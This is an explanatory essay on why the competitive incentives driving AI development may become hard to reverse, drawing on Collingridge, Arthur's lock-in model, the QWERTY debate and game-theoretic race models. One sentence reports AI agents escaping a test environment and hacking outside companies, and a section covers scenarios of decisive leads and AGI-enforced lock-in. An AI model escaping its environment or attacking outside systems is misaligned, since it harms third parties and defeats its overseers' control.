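# When to Act on the Incentives Driving AI Development, Before They Lock In

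## What it means for an incentive to lock in, and why timing matters

Companies and governments that develop artificial intelligence (AI) are under pressure to move fast to win customers, satisfy investors and stay ahead of foreign rivals. Some of that pressure leads them to take more risk than they would like. A recurring worry in AI governance is that these pressures become harder to change as money, hardware, political influence and dependence build up around them, so that a measure that would have worked early stops working later. That would be a reason to act before the evidence is complete, but early rules rest on poor information and can be hard to undo, which is a reason to wait.

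Two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, were a clear example in the summer of 2026. In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the company expected to slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. They thought a pause by one company alone would change who was in front and accomplish much less. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that pacing AI as it grows more capable was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Pacing means letting capabilities advance only as fast as safety work does. That week both companies endorsed an open letter from 1,224 employees of frontier AI firms, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that every company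 and every country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally.

So both companies said they would rather slow down together than race, but neither offered to go first. They did take some steps alone, though neither left the race. OpenAI had paused training after a security breach that month, and by September Altman was promising to slow down without waiting for Congress, though he added that pacing did not mean stopping (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026). In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed his own company's voluntary measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

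A destabilising incentive is a reward or fear that leads each developer or state to go faster, or take more risk, than all of them would choose together. A company that hurries because customers want its product is under such an incentive only if it and its rivals would all have gone slower had they been able to bind one another. Nobody can observe that joint choice until somebody offers a binding deal, so the evidence for it is mostly what companies say, and they may have other reasons to say it. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collected suspicions about those reasons, including that large firms use safety letters to keep competitors out. "It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive.

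### Where the pressure comes from

Profit is the most obvious incentive. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of companies in an outright race for market share and investors' cash, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) concedes that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom.

Investors' expectations also add pressure, because a profitable company can still lose its funding if it grows more slowly than its shareholders expected. Anthropic called for an industry-wide pause while it was preparing to go public at a valuation that Fortune (2026) put at almost $1 trillion. Karpf noted that by September the company was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the stock market depends on the AI story, which gives many shareholders, and the politicians who answer to them, a stake in rapid AI development.

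*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft paper on rivalry between governments, discusses the idea that a new military capability is most dangerous just after it is introduced, during a "break-in period" when errors and misunderstandings are likely. A state that feels threatened may deploy the technology before that period is over.

Fear of a rival gaining a decisive lead, one so large that nobody else could catch up or resist, often accompanies the other pressures but should be treated separately, because an actor with no interest in money or national prestige could still feel it. The fear may be strongest among cautious developers, who are the most alarmed by the prospect of a reckless one winning. Favaro and Clark called the incentive to defect quietly from a pause "enormous", because whoever carried on while others stopped could take the lead.

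Distinguishing the sources of pressure matters because different measures relieve them. A tax on profits does nothing to ease the pressure on a defence ministry that expects an adversary to pull ahead, and an arms treaty will not by itself ease the pressure from shareholders. The sources may also lock in at different speeds, and some may weaken. For instance, a fall in AI share prices could reduce the pressure from investors without changing the rivalry between states.

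### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that faces anyone who wants to act on these pressures early. While a technology is young, people can still change its course, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

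*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the dilemma, explains that this ignorance arises because a technology's effects show only once people have built it into products, deployed it and scaled it up. Early technologies also change easily, so a rule may target something that no longer exists two years later.

Change becomes harder later because of what Collingridge called entrenchment, in which other technologies, investments and habits grow up around the new technology and come to depend on it. He measured this difficulty by "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy once a decision turns out to be mistaken. According to Genus and Stirling, he found that technologies with high control costs, such as nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, have long lead times, come in large units, need a lot of capital and depend on specialised infrastructure.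 The data centres that train frontier models fit that description fairly well. Collingridge also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners forecast generous growth in demand and build supply to match, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the forecast comes true, which makes each round of building look prudent.

He treated competition as an obstacle separate from entrenchment. When firms or nations compete to perfect one version of the future, they stop exploring others and lose some of their ability to criticise the path they are on. This part of his work bears most directly on AI. A race has several deciders, rather than the single society deciding about a single technology in the usual account of the dilemma, and any one of them may know the harms and still be unable to act on that knowledge without falling behind.

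The dilemma does not by itself favour early action. Collingridge's remedies were mostly ways of making later correction easier: keeping several options open, preferring decisions with low fixed costs, and choosing systems in which people can find and repair mistakes quickly. His point about ignorance also applies to AI. Looking back at proposals from 2023 to pause development, Amodei thought they had made little sense because people could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones of the time. A supporter of the 2023 pause could answer that three more years of investment have made it harder to stop, and both may be right.

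It is easier to predict how an incentive will influence developers than what harms a technology will cause, which helps the case for acting early. Nobody in 2023 could have listed the harms of the models of 2026, but we don't need such a list to see that developers who fear losing will be tempted to cut corners. It is much harder to know in advance how large the effect is, and whether a given measure would reduce it or only move the race somewhere else.

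### Path dependence, lock-in and the point of no return

A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of early events as well as on present conditions. Suppose a government caps the size of training runs before companies have signed ten-year contracts for data centres. The companies have to give up a plan. If the same cap arrives a year after they sign, with the technology unchanged, they also lose the value of the contracts and have more reason to fight the cap. Path dependence often comes from increasing returns, where each step along a path makes the next more attractive. The economist W. Brian Arthur built the standard model of this.

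Lock-in is a stronger condition than path dependence. A path has locked in when those who would have to bear the losses from leaving it are unable or unwilling to do so. Many path-dependent processes never lock in, since a bad early choice can have lasting effects and still be worth reversing. The incentives on developers and states have locked in when they keep racing because everyone who could change their reasons for racing is unable or unwilling to accept the losses involved.

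A counter-incentive is the payment, penalty or assurance needed to make an actor choose restraint. An incentive is practically irresistible when the counter-incentive needed is larger than any available coalition can or will supply. A wider coalition can supply a larger counter-incentive and can also reduce the amount needed, as some invented figures show. Suppose a company expects a six-month pause on its own to cost it $30 billion, mostly because customers would leave for its rival, and values the added safety at $5 billion. It would need another $25 billion to make pausing worthwhile, and nobody inside the company can make up the difference. A government could, by imposing a large enough fine for continuing. It could also order both companies to pause at once. Customers would then have nowhere to go, so the cost of pausing might drop to $8 billion and the shortfall to $3 billion.

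A single company may therefore be unable to resist an incentive that a government can readily resist. A government can also provide some assurances that no company can give itself, and some of these require little public spending. For example, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, published an argument that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages AI companies from cooperating on safety, and that policymakers could offer clearer protection.

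A government may in turn face a foreign rival, and then it has to make the same calculation. People disagree about how many governments would have to act together. The newsletter mtslive, in *America First*, asked whether the United States could pace AI by itself, on the premise that no other country can produce a frontier model. If that premise is right, one government might be enough. But Axios reported a fear among American companies and officials that Chinese models were closing the gap and that a unilateral slowdown would hand China the lead. If they are right, at least two governments would have to act together, and each would need some way to check on the other.

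Sinofsky is right that the companies could just stop, and this is consistent with calling the incentive practically irresistible. The directors of an AI company could halt its training runs tomorrow and accept the loss. To call the incentive practically irresistible is to predict that they won't, given what they would lose by stopping, and that nobody else will change what they would lose. "Can or will" also covers two kinds of failure. One government may lack the legal power to restrain its companies, while another has the power but would rather win the race. The race continues either way, but new laws would help only in the first country.

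The point of no return is the moment at which a destabilising incentive becomes practically irresistible. Its timing depends on how much counter-incentive is needed and the most that any available coalition would supply. A gap between the two can open because the pressure to race grows, or because regulators lose staff, allied governments fall out or companies gain influence over the people who would restrain them, even if that pressure stays flat. Some gaps are temporary, because a shock can restore the willingness to act. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, and nine days later Axios described momentum for a slowdown as being at a historic tipping point. Claiming that the point of no return has passed therefore also means claiming that no likely shock would bring the willingness to act back up to the level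 needed.

### Locked-in incentives and locked-in values

Writers on the long-term future use "lock-in" for something larger. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) ask what would become possible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They say a feature of the long-run future locks in at a given time if it was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Their chief concern is global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt others. They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an AGI-run institution and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. They claim only that this is feasible,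 and allow that almost nobody might want to build such an institution.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill discusses how likely lock-in is and describes how a dominant power might achieve it. That power would train an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, give it control of law enforcement and the military, store copies in many places, and periodically reload the original to check that its successors had not drifted. MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove many of the past causes of change, such as the death of rulers, new generations with new values, unforeseen inventions and pressure from outsiders. This is his reply to the objection that history has been in constant flux and no regime has managed anything of the sort.

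Incentive lock-in concerns the pressures on those who build AI, whereas value lock-in concerns what those in power will want, and for how long. Either can happen without the other. A race that nobody could stop might still leave power spread among many countries, and governments that were not racing at all might lock in values by treaty. Some measures against incentive lock-in could even raise the risk of value lock-in, since an institution strong enough to hold every state to a pause would itself be a concentration of power.

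Still, a locked-in race could lead to locked-in values. If no one can slow down, developers will still be competing when AI starts to speed up its own improvement. MacAskill expects that capabilities would then grow fast enough to turn even a small lead into a decisive one, for a country or an alliance, and that the winner would probably act to protect its position. Even without a plan for permanent rule, a government secure for ten years could use them to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure forty more, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return for values could therefore come well before the technology for permanent control exists. MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. That would narrow the typical spread of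 outcomes, measured by the standard deviation, by about 18%. The estimate is a personal judgement about how much of the future may be settled, not about the chance that a race becomes unstoppable.

Whether to act early on the incentives behind AI development depends on three questions of fact. The first is whether these incentives strengthen with time. Rising investment alone doesn't show that they do; the counter-incentive needed to offset them would also have to grow faster than the means of supplying it. The second is whether early action works better than late action. Even if the incentives are strengthening, it might not, because early measures could aim at the wrong target or wear off before they matter. The third is whether anyone can identify the point of no return before it has passed.

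## How small early advantages become hard to reverse

Economists have studied how early choices become hard to reverse mostly by looking at technologies that compete for customers. W. Brian Arthur's 1980s model of increasing returns explains precisely why changing course can get harder the longer it is delayed, although the model is not about AI or races.

### Arthur's model

The best-known version is in Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), which followed a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks A or B and keeps it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Both technologies improve with use, so a newcomer's payoff from either one is their own taste for it plus a bonus for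 each person who has already chosen it.

At first, everyone chooses the technology they prefer. A's lead goes up by one when the next person prefers A and down by one when they prefer B, so it drifts randomly, like the running score in a series of coin tosses. Eventually, one technology gets far enough ahead that its bonus outweighs people's tastes.

To find out how far, take a newcomer who prefers B. Let t be the extra value this person puts on B, and g the amount that each earlier adopter adds to a technology's payoff. If n_A people have chosen A and n_B have chosen B, the newcomer goes against their own taste and picks A when

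g × n_A > t + g × n_B, which is the same as n_A − n_B > t / g.

If a newcomer's preference for B is worth 10 and each earlier adopter adds 0.5 to a technology's value, A's critical lead is 10 / 0.5 = 20 adopters. At a lead of exactly 20 the newcomer is indifferent, and beyond it even people who prefer B choose A. Each of them adds to A's lead, so without outside help the lead can only grow. Arthur proved that one technology must eventually take the whole market in this way, but nobody can predict which.

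The market may still look open when it locks in. If both groups have equally strong tastes, it takes 400 arrivals on average for either technology to get 20 ahead. With 400 adopters, a lead of 20 means that 210 people have chosen A and 190 have chosen B, so the market has locked in to A when its share is only 52.5%.

None of this happens when a technology becomes less attractive as more people adopt it. Hydroelectric power, for instance, gets more expensive as builders use up the best dam sites. Any lead then tends to shrink, competing technologies share the market, and the order in which people adopted them makes no lasting difference.

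### What it costs to reverse a lead

Now suppose a government wants to bring people back to B. To win a newcomer who prefers B, it must pay slightly more than the difference between A's bonus and the newcomer's own taste for B, which is half of A's lead, minus 10. Paying exactly that amount would leave the newcomer indifferent. After lock-in, every arrival adds one to A's lead, so the lead also measures how long the government has waited.

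| A's lead | Subsidy to win back the next adopter who prefers B | Total cost of bringing the lead back to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 10 | 105 |
| 100 | 40 | 1,620 |

The subsidy per person rises linearly with the lead. The total rises much faster, roughly with the square of the lead beyond 20, because a government that acts late has to win back more people and pay each of them more. These totals are too low if some of the people who arrive prefer A, since they assume that everyone prefers B. If those who prefer A have equally strong tastes, each of them costs 20 more.

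The subsidy is a counter-incentive in the sense defined earlier, and the example shows that lock-in and practical irresistibility have different thresholds. Arthur calls the market locked in once the lead passes 20. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical appendix, describes that threshold as "a point of no return". But at a lead of 22, a government can still win the next adopter with a subsidy of a little over 1. If it is willing to pay up to 10 per person, the pull of A becomes practically irresistible only at a lead of 40.

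Early subsidies, by contrast, change the odds. Suppose the government pays 5 to everyone who chooses B, starting with the first arrival. Those who prefer B will keep choosing it until A leads by 30, and those who prefer A will choose B once B leads by 10. B's chance of taking the market rises from 50% to about 75%. If the government waits until A leads by 40 to offer the same 5, the subsidy changes nobody's choice.

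Arthur concluded that a government that clearly favours one technology should steer adoption towards it from the outset. But a young technology's eventual payoff may be hard to establish, as he noted of the controversy over solar subsidies, and exploring many paths is expensive. His model therefore contains both halves of Collingridge's dilemma.

### When the market picks the worse option

In the basic model, neither technology is better for everyone. Arthur also described a case in which all adopters have the same tastes and still end up with the worse technology. A's payoff is 10 for the first adopter and rises by 1 with every ten adopters. B's payoff starts at only 4 but rises by 3 with every ten. Each newcomer compares the current payoffs and chooses A, so nobody adopts B. Yet after 40 adoptions, B's payoff would have been 16 and A's only 14. Scott Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing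 Returns, and Lock-In*, a short retrospective, credits Arthur with showing that the old belief that markets choose the best technology holds only under certain conditions.

The result depends on strong simplifying assumptions, most of which Arthur pointed out himself. Nobody in the model can wait for a technology to improve, nobody's payoff depends on what later adopters do, and nobody owns either technology. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis criticized the last assumption in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They argued that an owner of B who could foresee its payoffs would pay early adopters to choose it and charge later ones. With Arthur's numbers, the owner would pay 6 to each of the first ten adopters and 3 to each of the next ten, 90 in all, and could recover this from later adopters by the fiftieth.

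Liebowitz and Margolis separated three claims that writers on path dependence often conflate. First-degree path dependence means only that an early choice has lasting effects, at no loss, as when someone parts their hair on the left one morning and does so for life. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that when it was made. Third-degree path dependence is an error that people could have corrected at the time, because the better option was known and available. They accepted that the first two are common but argued that the third is rare, since anyone who sees a better path may be able to profit by leading others onto it.

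If AI developers are racing into harms that nobody can foresee, the outcome would be regrettable, but only in the second degree. However, the companies that say they would rather slow down together are claiming to know of a better joint outcome already. If a verifiable agreement is feasible, failing to reach it would be an error of the third degree. Liebowitz and Margolis would expect somebody to profit by arranging the deal, but it is hard to see who could, since nobody can own an industry-wide pause or charge the public for the safety it brings.

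### The dispute over QWERTY

The most famous example of path dependence is the typewriter keyboard, whose history the economic historian Paul David told in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Sholes spent years rearranging the keys to stop the typebars from jamming, and Remington took over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival makers had found ways to avoid jamming and could offer more sensible layouts. The "Ideal" keyboard, for example, had a row of ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main rivals started to offer QWERTY as well.

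David's explanation was touch typing, which developed in the late 1880s on Remington's keyboard. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the keyboard that offices had. Changing a layout was becoming cheap for manufacturers, while relearning one remained expensive for typists, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew. David claimed that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". As evidence, he cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a layout patented by August Dvorak, in which the gain in speed supposedly repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

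Liebowitz and Margolis's *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's keyboard layout. Their later article in *Reason*, *Typing Errors* (1996), describes flaws in a Navy study of the two layouts. The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak's keyboard and gave 18 others extra practice on QWERTY, but it measured the two groups differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, and the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough by itself to cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half. Dvorak held the patent on his keyboard and was the Navy's leading expert on such studies during the war, and one later researcher reported that Dvorak had run the experiment himself.

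That researcher, Earle Strong, ran a more careful test for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to get back to their old speed on the new keyboard. After that, they improved more slowly than ten matched typists practising on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also showed that QWERTY had faced real competition. In 1889 a typist using a rival layout typed 142 words a minute in a five-minute demonstration.

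Both positions are partly right. In his survey *Path Dependence*, Douglas Puffert, an economic historian sympathetic to David, accepts that the cost of switching keyboards outweighs the benefit, so staying with QWERTY is not a market failure. He also points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's main mechanism, the typing schools. They argued that manufacturers could have trained typists on other layouts, but did not show that any had done so in the years that mattered. And QWERTY does seem to be somewhat worse. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman put its disadvantage at about 10%, while the studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cited put it at 6% at most. So early events probably did decide which keyboard we use, and its disadvantage is too small to justify switching.

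A better example of a costly lock-in, also from Puffert's survey, is the small coal wagon that British railways used until after the Second World War. The historian Peter Scott estimated that larger, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But collieries and other firms owned many of the old wagons, and the law required the railways to carry them or pay compensation. The railways would also have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone, which happened only after the government nationalised the railways and the mines. No single owner could fix this widely recognised problem, which makes it a closer parallel to the AI race than the keyboard is. The case also shows that someone with enough authority can reverse a lock-in late, though Puffert leaves open whether the gain would have justified the cost of changing the institutions sooner.

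### Why politics may lock in more firmly

The political scientist Paul Pierson applied these ideas to government in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). He accepted that Liebowitz and Margolis might be right about many products. But no one can patent a constitution or raise venture capital to build a court system, so the profit motive cannot be relied on to correct a bad institution. Liebowitz and Margolis also assume working markets, which themselves depend on institutions that somebody had to build.

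Pierson gave several reasons to expect increasing returns in politics. What one person can achieve there usually depends on how many others join in, which favours causes and organisations that already have members. Those who hold power can use it to change the rules in their own favour, and lobbying by a growing industry is one way this might happen in AI. It is also hard to judge results in politics, so people may not realise that a policy has failed. Mistakes are harder to correct than in markets, where a firm with a poor product loses money fairly quickly. Politicians tend to look only a few years ahead, and designers of political institutions often make them hard to change on purpose.

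He also passed on the economist Douglass North's remark that if a society's institutions reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates. Their skills and ships will then be worth much less under any other arrangement. North's point is about incentives rather than technologies, so it is closer to the worry about AI than Arthur's model is.

Political scientists use the term "critical juncture" for a period when several paths are open and the choice among them shapes what follows for a long time. To explain why such periods matter, Pierson described an urn that contains one black ball and one red ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first draw is black, the share of black balls rises from 50% to 67%. Once the urn holds 50 of each colour, another black draw raises the share by only half a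 percentage point.

In the urn, the critical juncture always comes at the start, but in politics it may come much later, because a war or a scandal can reopen a question that seemed closed. People often recognise a critical juncture only afterwards, from what did or didn't follow. In July 2026, when Axios described a historic tipping point for a slowdown, nobody could have known whether it was one.

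Increasing returns can also favour restraint. A government that sets up an inspectorate early will have trained inspectors and established procedures a few years later, along with companies that have already paid to comply and don't want less careful rivals to undercut them. Each of these makes further regulation easier. But a badly designed inspectorate would become entrenched in the same way, which is a reason to wait until someone knows how to design a good one.

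### Increasing returns in AI

Pierson lists four conditions, taken from Arthur's later work, that produce increasing returns: high set-up costs, learning through use, benefits from choosing what others choose, and expectations that tend to be self-fulfilling. AI development meets all four to some extent, but the feedbacks differ a good deal in strength and in what they would lock in.

A frontier model is very expensive to train, but serving one more user costs little by comparison. A developer with many users therefore has a lower training cost per user, which favours large companies and keeps newcomers out. This advantage creates less lock-in than it appears to, because models go out of date quickly and the developer must pay to train each new one. Last year's users do nothing to reduce that cost, whereas in Arthur's model every past adopter adds permanently to a technology's advantage.

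A company with more customers can use the revenue to pay for a larger training run, and a better model should attract more customers. This advantage matters less if investors will back a company that has fallen behind. Liebowitz and Margolis would expect them to, since capital markets exist partly to fund products that lose money at first. A company with little revenue could then stay in the race, but it would owe its investors the growth it promised them. Outside funding would therefore make it less likely that one company wins everything, but more likely that all of them feel pressure to hurry.

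AI that speeds up AI research could be the strongest source of all, because it would let a lead grow without any customers being involved. A developer with better models does research faster and so gets even better models. This loop is why MacAskill expects that a small lead could become decisive. The loop could slow down because discoveries may get harder to make as the easier ones run out, and because experiments need chips as well as ideas. If each doubling of research effort brings a smaller improvement than the last, the leader's advantage may level off and let rivals catch up. Arthur found that two technologies can share a market when their increasing returns run out in this way. Historical cases are of little help in judging the strength of this loop, because technologies like the typewriter did not help design their successors.

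Data centres are the most visible commitment, but their effect on the speed of AI development is uncertain. Puffert calls durable equipment the most trivial source of path dependence, because its effect lasts only until the equipment wears out. But a data centre's parts don't all need replacing at once. The chips need replacing much sooner than the building, the grid connection or the power plant, so the commitment can outlast any one part if each replacement is chosen to fit what remains. Railways have kept their gauge for two centuries this way, by buying new wheels to fit the old track. However, a data centre that trains new models can also run existing ones. This gives its owner a strong reason to keep selling AI, but the reason to keep racing to build new models is strong only if repaying the building's debts depends on revenue that existing models can't earn.

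Specialised workers and suppliers tend to gather in one place, as they did in Silicon Valley, and to adapt to the equipment already in use. This makes it hard for a new region or an unfamiliar kind of chip to compete. It is much less of an obstacle to slowing the industry down, since a slower industry would still need most of the same engineers and factories, and some of those engineers could work on safety instead.

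Expectations may matter more than any of this hardware. Arthur noted in 1989 that lock-in can get worse when adopters rationally anticipate what others will choose. Something similar could happen between governments if each expects the others to race and prepares to do the same, since those preparations will confirm what the others feared. This can start without any payment between governments, and an assurance that all of them believed could in principle end it without payment too.

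Other forces keep any one developer from locking in its lead. Rivals can read published methods, hire people who know the unpublished ones, and train a cheaper model on the answers of a better one, a practice called distillation. Users can also switch easily because most models take instructions in ordinary language. A person who has learned one can use another the same day, whereas Strong's typists needed weeks. Switching may get harder as people let AI agents keep their files and act through their accounts.

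An early lead can be lost quickly, as it was in video recorders. According to Liebowitz and Margolis, Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Then RCA brought out a machine in the rival VHS format that could record for four hours, and VHS was outselling Betamax within months. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS. Increasing returns helped the latecomer, since manufacturers and shops backed VHS partly because they saw others doing so. Because imitation is so cheap, an AI company's lead looks at least as fragile as Sony's was, unless automated research proves a much stronger feedback than the other feedbacks.

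### From a locked-in technology to a locked-in race

Arthur's theory explains how buyers can get stuck with one technology or supplier. It doesn't by itself show that developers can get stuck with the incentive to race, and customer lock-in may even weaken that incentive. A company that had locked in its customers and had no close rival could slow down. Cheap imitation protects customers from such lock-in, but it also means that a leader has to keep improving its products to stay ahead. Some of the best evidence against lock-in to a single AI company is therefore also evidence of strong pressure to race.

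If racing and pacing are the two technologies, and developers and states are the adopters, the model requires racing to become more attractive relative to pacing as more of them race. This is plausible in one respect, because a company that paces loses fewer customers when others pace too. But if racing is the better choice however many others pace, the incentive to race would be as strong at the start as later. Restraint could then never have sustained itself, even early on, and the order of events would make no difference.

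In that case, delay makes matters worse only if racing has lasting effects that make it harder to stop, such as debts taken on in the expectation of rapid growth, or rivals arming themselves in response. North's pirates are in this position once they have bought their ships. Whether AI developers are also in this position depends on how much each would gain by racing while the others held back, and on how that gain changes as the race goes on.

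## Models of AI races: when restraint can hold and when it breaks down

In Arthur's model, each adopter chooses only once. AI developers choose repeatedly and watch one another, so what a firm gains by racing depends on how its rivals respond. Game theorists analyze such situations by looking for equilibria, which are sets of strategies where nobody can do better by changing only their own. Models of AI races differ over whether restraint can be an equilibrium, and most of all over whether greater danger makes restraint more likely or has no effect on it.

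### Early models

Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In it, each team decides once how much safety to give up for speed, and competition pushes all of them to give up more. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports the less obvious result that a catastrophe becomes more likely when teams know too much about each other's progress. This is plausibly because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows that a small cut in safety could put it in front.

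*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a multi-round race in a population of developers who tend to copy whoever is doing best. Safe developers pay for precautions and move one step per round, while unsafe developers skip the precautions and move s steps. If an unsafe developer wins, there is a probability p that a disaster wipes out all its earnings.

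Suppose that skipping precautions makes development s = 1.5 times as fast, and that the final prize is much larger than the earnings along the way. Let p be the probability that skipping precautions causes a disaster. If p is above 0.78 (1 − 1/(3s)), safe development spreads on its own. If p is below 0.33 (1 − 1/s), developers as a group do better by skipping precautions. Between those values, they would all do better if everyone took precautions, but skipping them spreads anyway.

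Han and colleagues then let safe developers punish unsafe ones by slowing them down, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, though this also slowed the punishers. In the middle range of risk, punishment reduced unsafe development even when the punishers lost a lot of speed relative to the effect on their targets. In the low-risk range, punishment that slowed its targets a lot and the punishers little suppressed risk-taking that would have benefited the group, which the researchers call over-regulation. Rewards that sped up safe developers avoided this problem but were usually less effective in the middle range. Citing Collingridge's dilemma, Han and colleagues concluded that rewards are the safer choice while nobody knows how large the risk is, and that penalties may work better once it is clearly high.

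In this model, a disaster ruins only the developer who caused it, so the warning about over-regulation applies better to a failed product than to a global catastrophe. Developers might gladly take a risk that everyone else would refuse.

### Two firms and a safety level

Prompted by Amodei's September 2026 call for pacing, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* whether profit-seeking firms could keep to a safe pace without a government making them. In their model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and each firm's capability grows at the speed it chooses. The safety level, which is the capability that current safety work can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

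D is the amount by which the more capable firm's capability exceeds the safety level. There is no danger while D is zero or less. Once D is positive, a disaster can strike at any moment, at a rate λ that may rise with D. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. During a pause, existing models remain dangerous until safety work catches up.

Before any disaster, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's capability. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

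Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always moves at speed 1. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level race up to the safety level and then advance at speed g, in step with safety work. A firm that falls behind races to catch up, and a firm that is ahead waits for the other if waiting benefits the leader.

The outcome depends on how λ compares with two cutoffs. The lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), is how much faster both firms' profits grow if both race instead of pacing, since each then moves faster by 1 − g. When λ is below this cutoff, the extra growth outweighs the danger. A firm that races then gets at least what it would get if both raced, whatever its rival does, so a promise to pace would not hold.

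The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, the growth a leader gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. The leader gets no benefit from a slower rival in this case, so slowing alone, even briefly, is worthwhile only when λ is larger than this cutoff.

| Danger | Starting level with each other and with safety |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not |
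| λ between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium and the strategy of always racing is not |

If the danger rises with D, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the constant rate that would make racing from the safety level equally valuable.

Suppose α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, with a constant danger of λ = 0.8 whenever D is positive. The cutoffs are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, so the danger lies between them. In units of a firm's current profit, permanent pacing is worth 1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1 / 2.5 = 0.400, and permanent racing is worth 1 / (r − α + β + λ) = 1 / 2.8 ≈ 0.357. Both firms would be 12% better off pacing, but both will race if each expects the other to.

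This middle range fits the definition of a destabilising incentive, since each firm goes faster than the two would choose together. Below the lower cutoff, the two firms would choose to race even if they could bind each other, so an agreement between them would not slow them down. The public might still want them to slow down, because a disaster in the model costs the firms only their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the wider damage.

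In another of their examples, the leader's best choice depends on how its rival responds. The leader starts at the safety level, 0.1 ahead of its rival, and the danger rises with D but is equivalent to a constant rate of 0.9. Racing immediately is worth 0.345 to the leader. Slowing down until the rival catches up is worth only 0.340 if the rival then keeps racing, but about 0.370 if the rival starts pacing. So the leader should slow down first only if it expects the rival to pace after catching up, and the model does not determine whether it should expect that.

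### Why a large overshoot makes restraint harder

Suppose the two firms are tied and have already raced past the safety level. To return to safe pacing, they must pause for D / g units of time while safety work catches up. During that pause their profits stop growing, but the danger continues. The further they have gone, the longer they must pause and the less likely they are to survive the pause.

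Fudenberg and Koh define D̄ as the distance at which waiting and racing are worth the same. Beyond it, tied firms race forever even under the pacing strategy. In the example above, the value of waiting and then pacing is

1/3.8 + (0.4 − 1/3.8) × e^(−3.8 D/g),

where 3.8 is the discount rate plus the danger. Setting this equal to 0.357 gives D̄ ≈ 0.049.

| Distance above the safety level | Length of pause needed | Value of pausing, then pacing | Value of racing |
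|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.357 |
| 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.376 | 0.357 |
| 0.049 | 0.10 | 0.357 | 0.357 |
| 0.100 | 0.20 | 0.327 | 0.357 |

When both firms race, the distance grows at 1 − g = 0.5, so they reach D̄ about 0.1 units of time after passing the safety level. The model's unit of time has no fixed length in months, but with these numbers, 0.1 units is long enough for the firms to discount future profits by about a quarter and run a nearly 8% risk of disaster.

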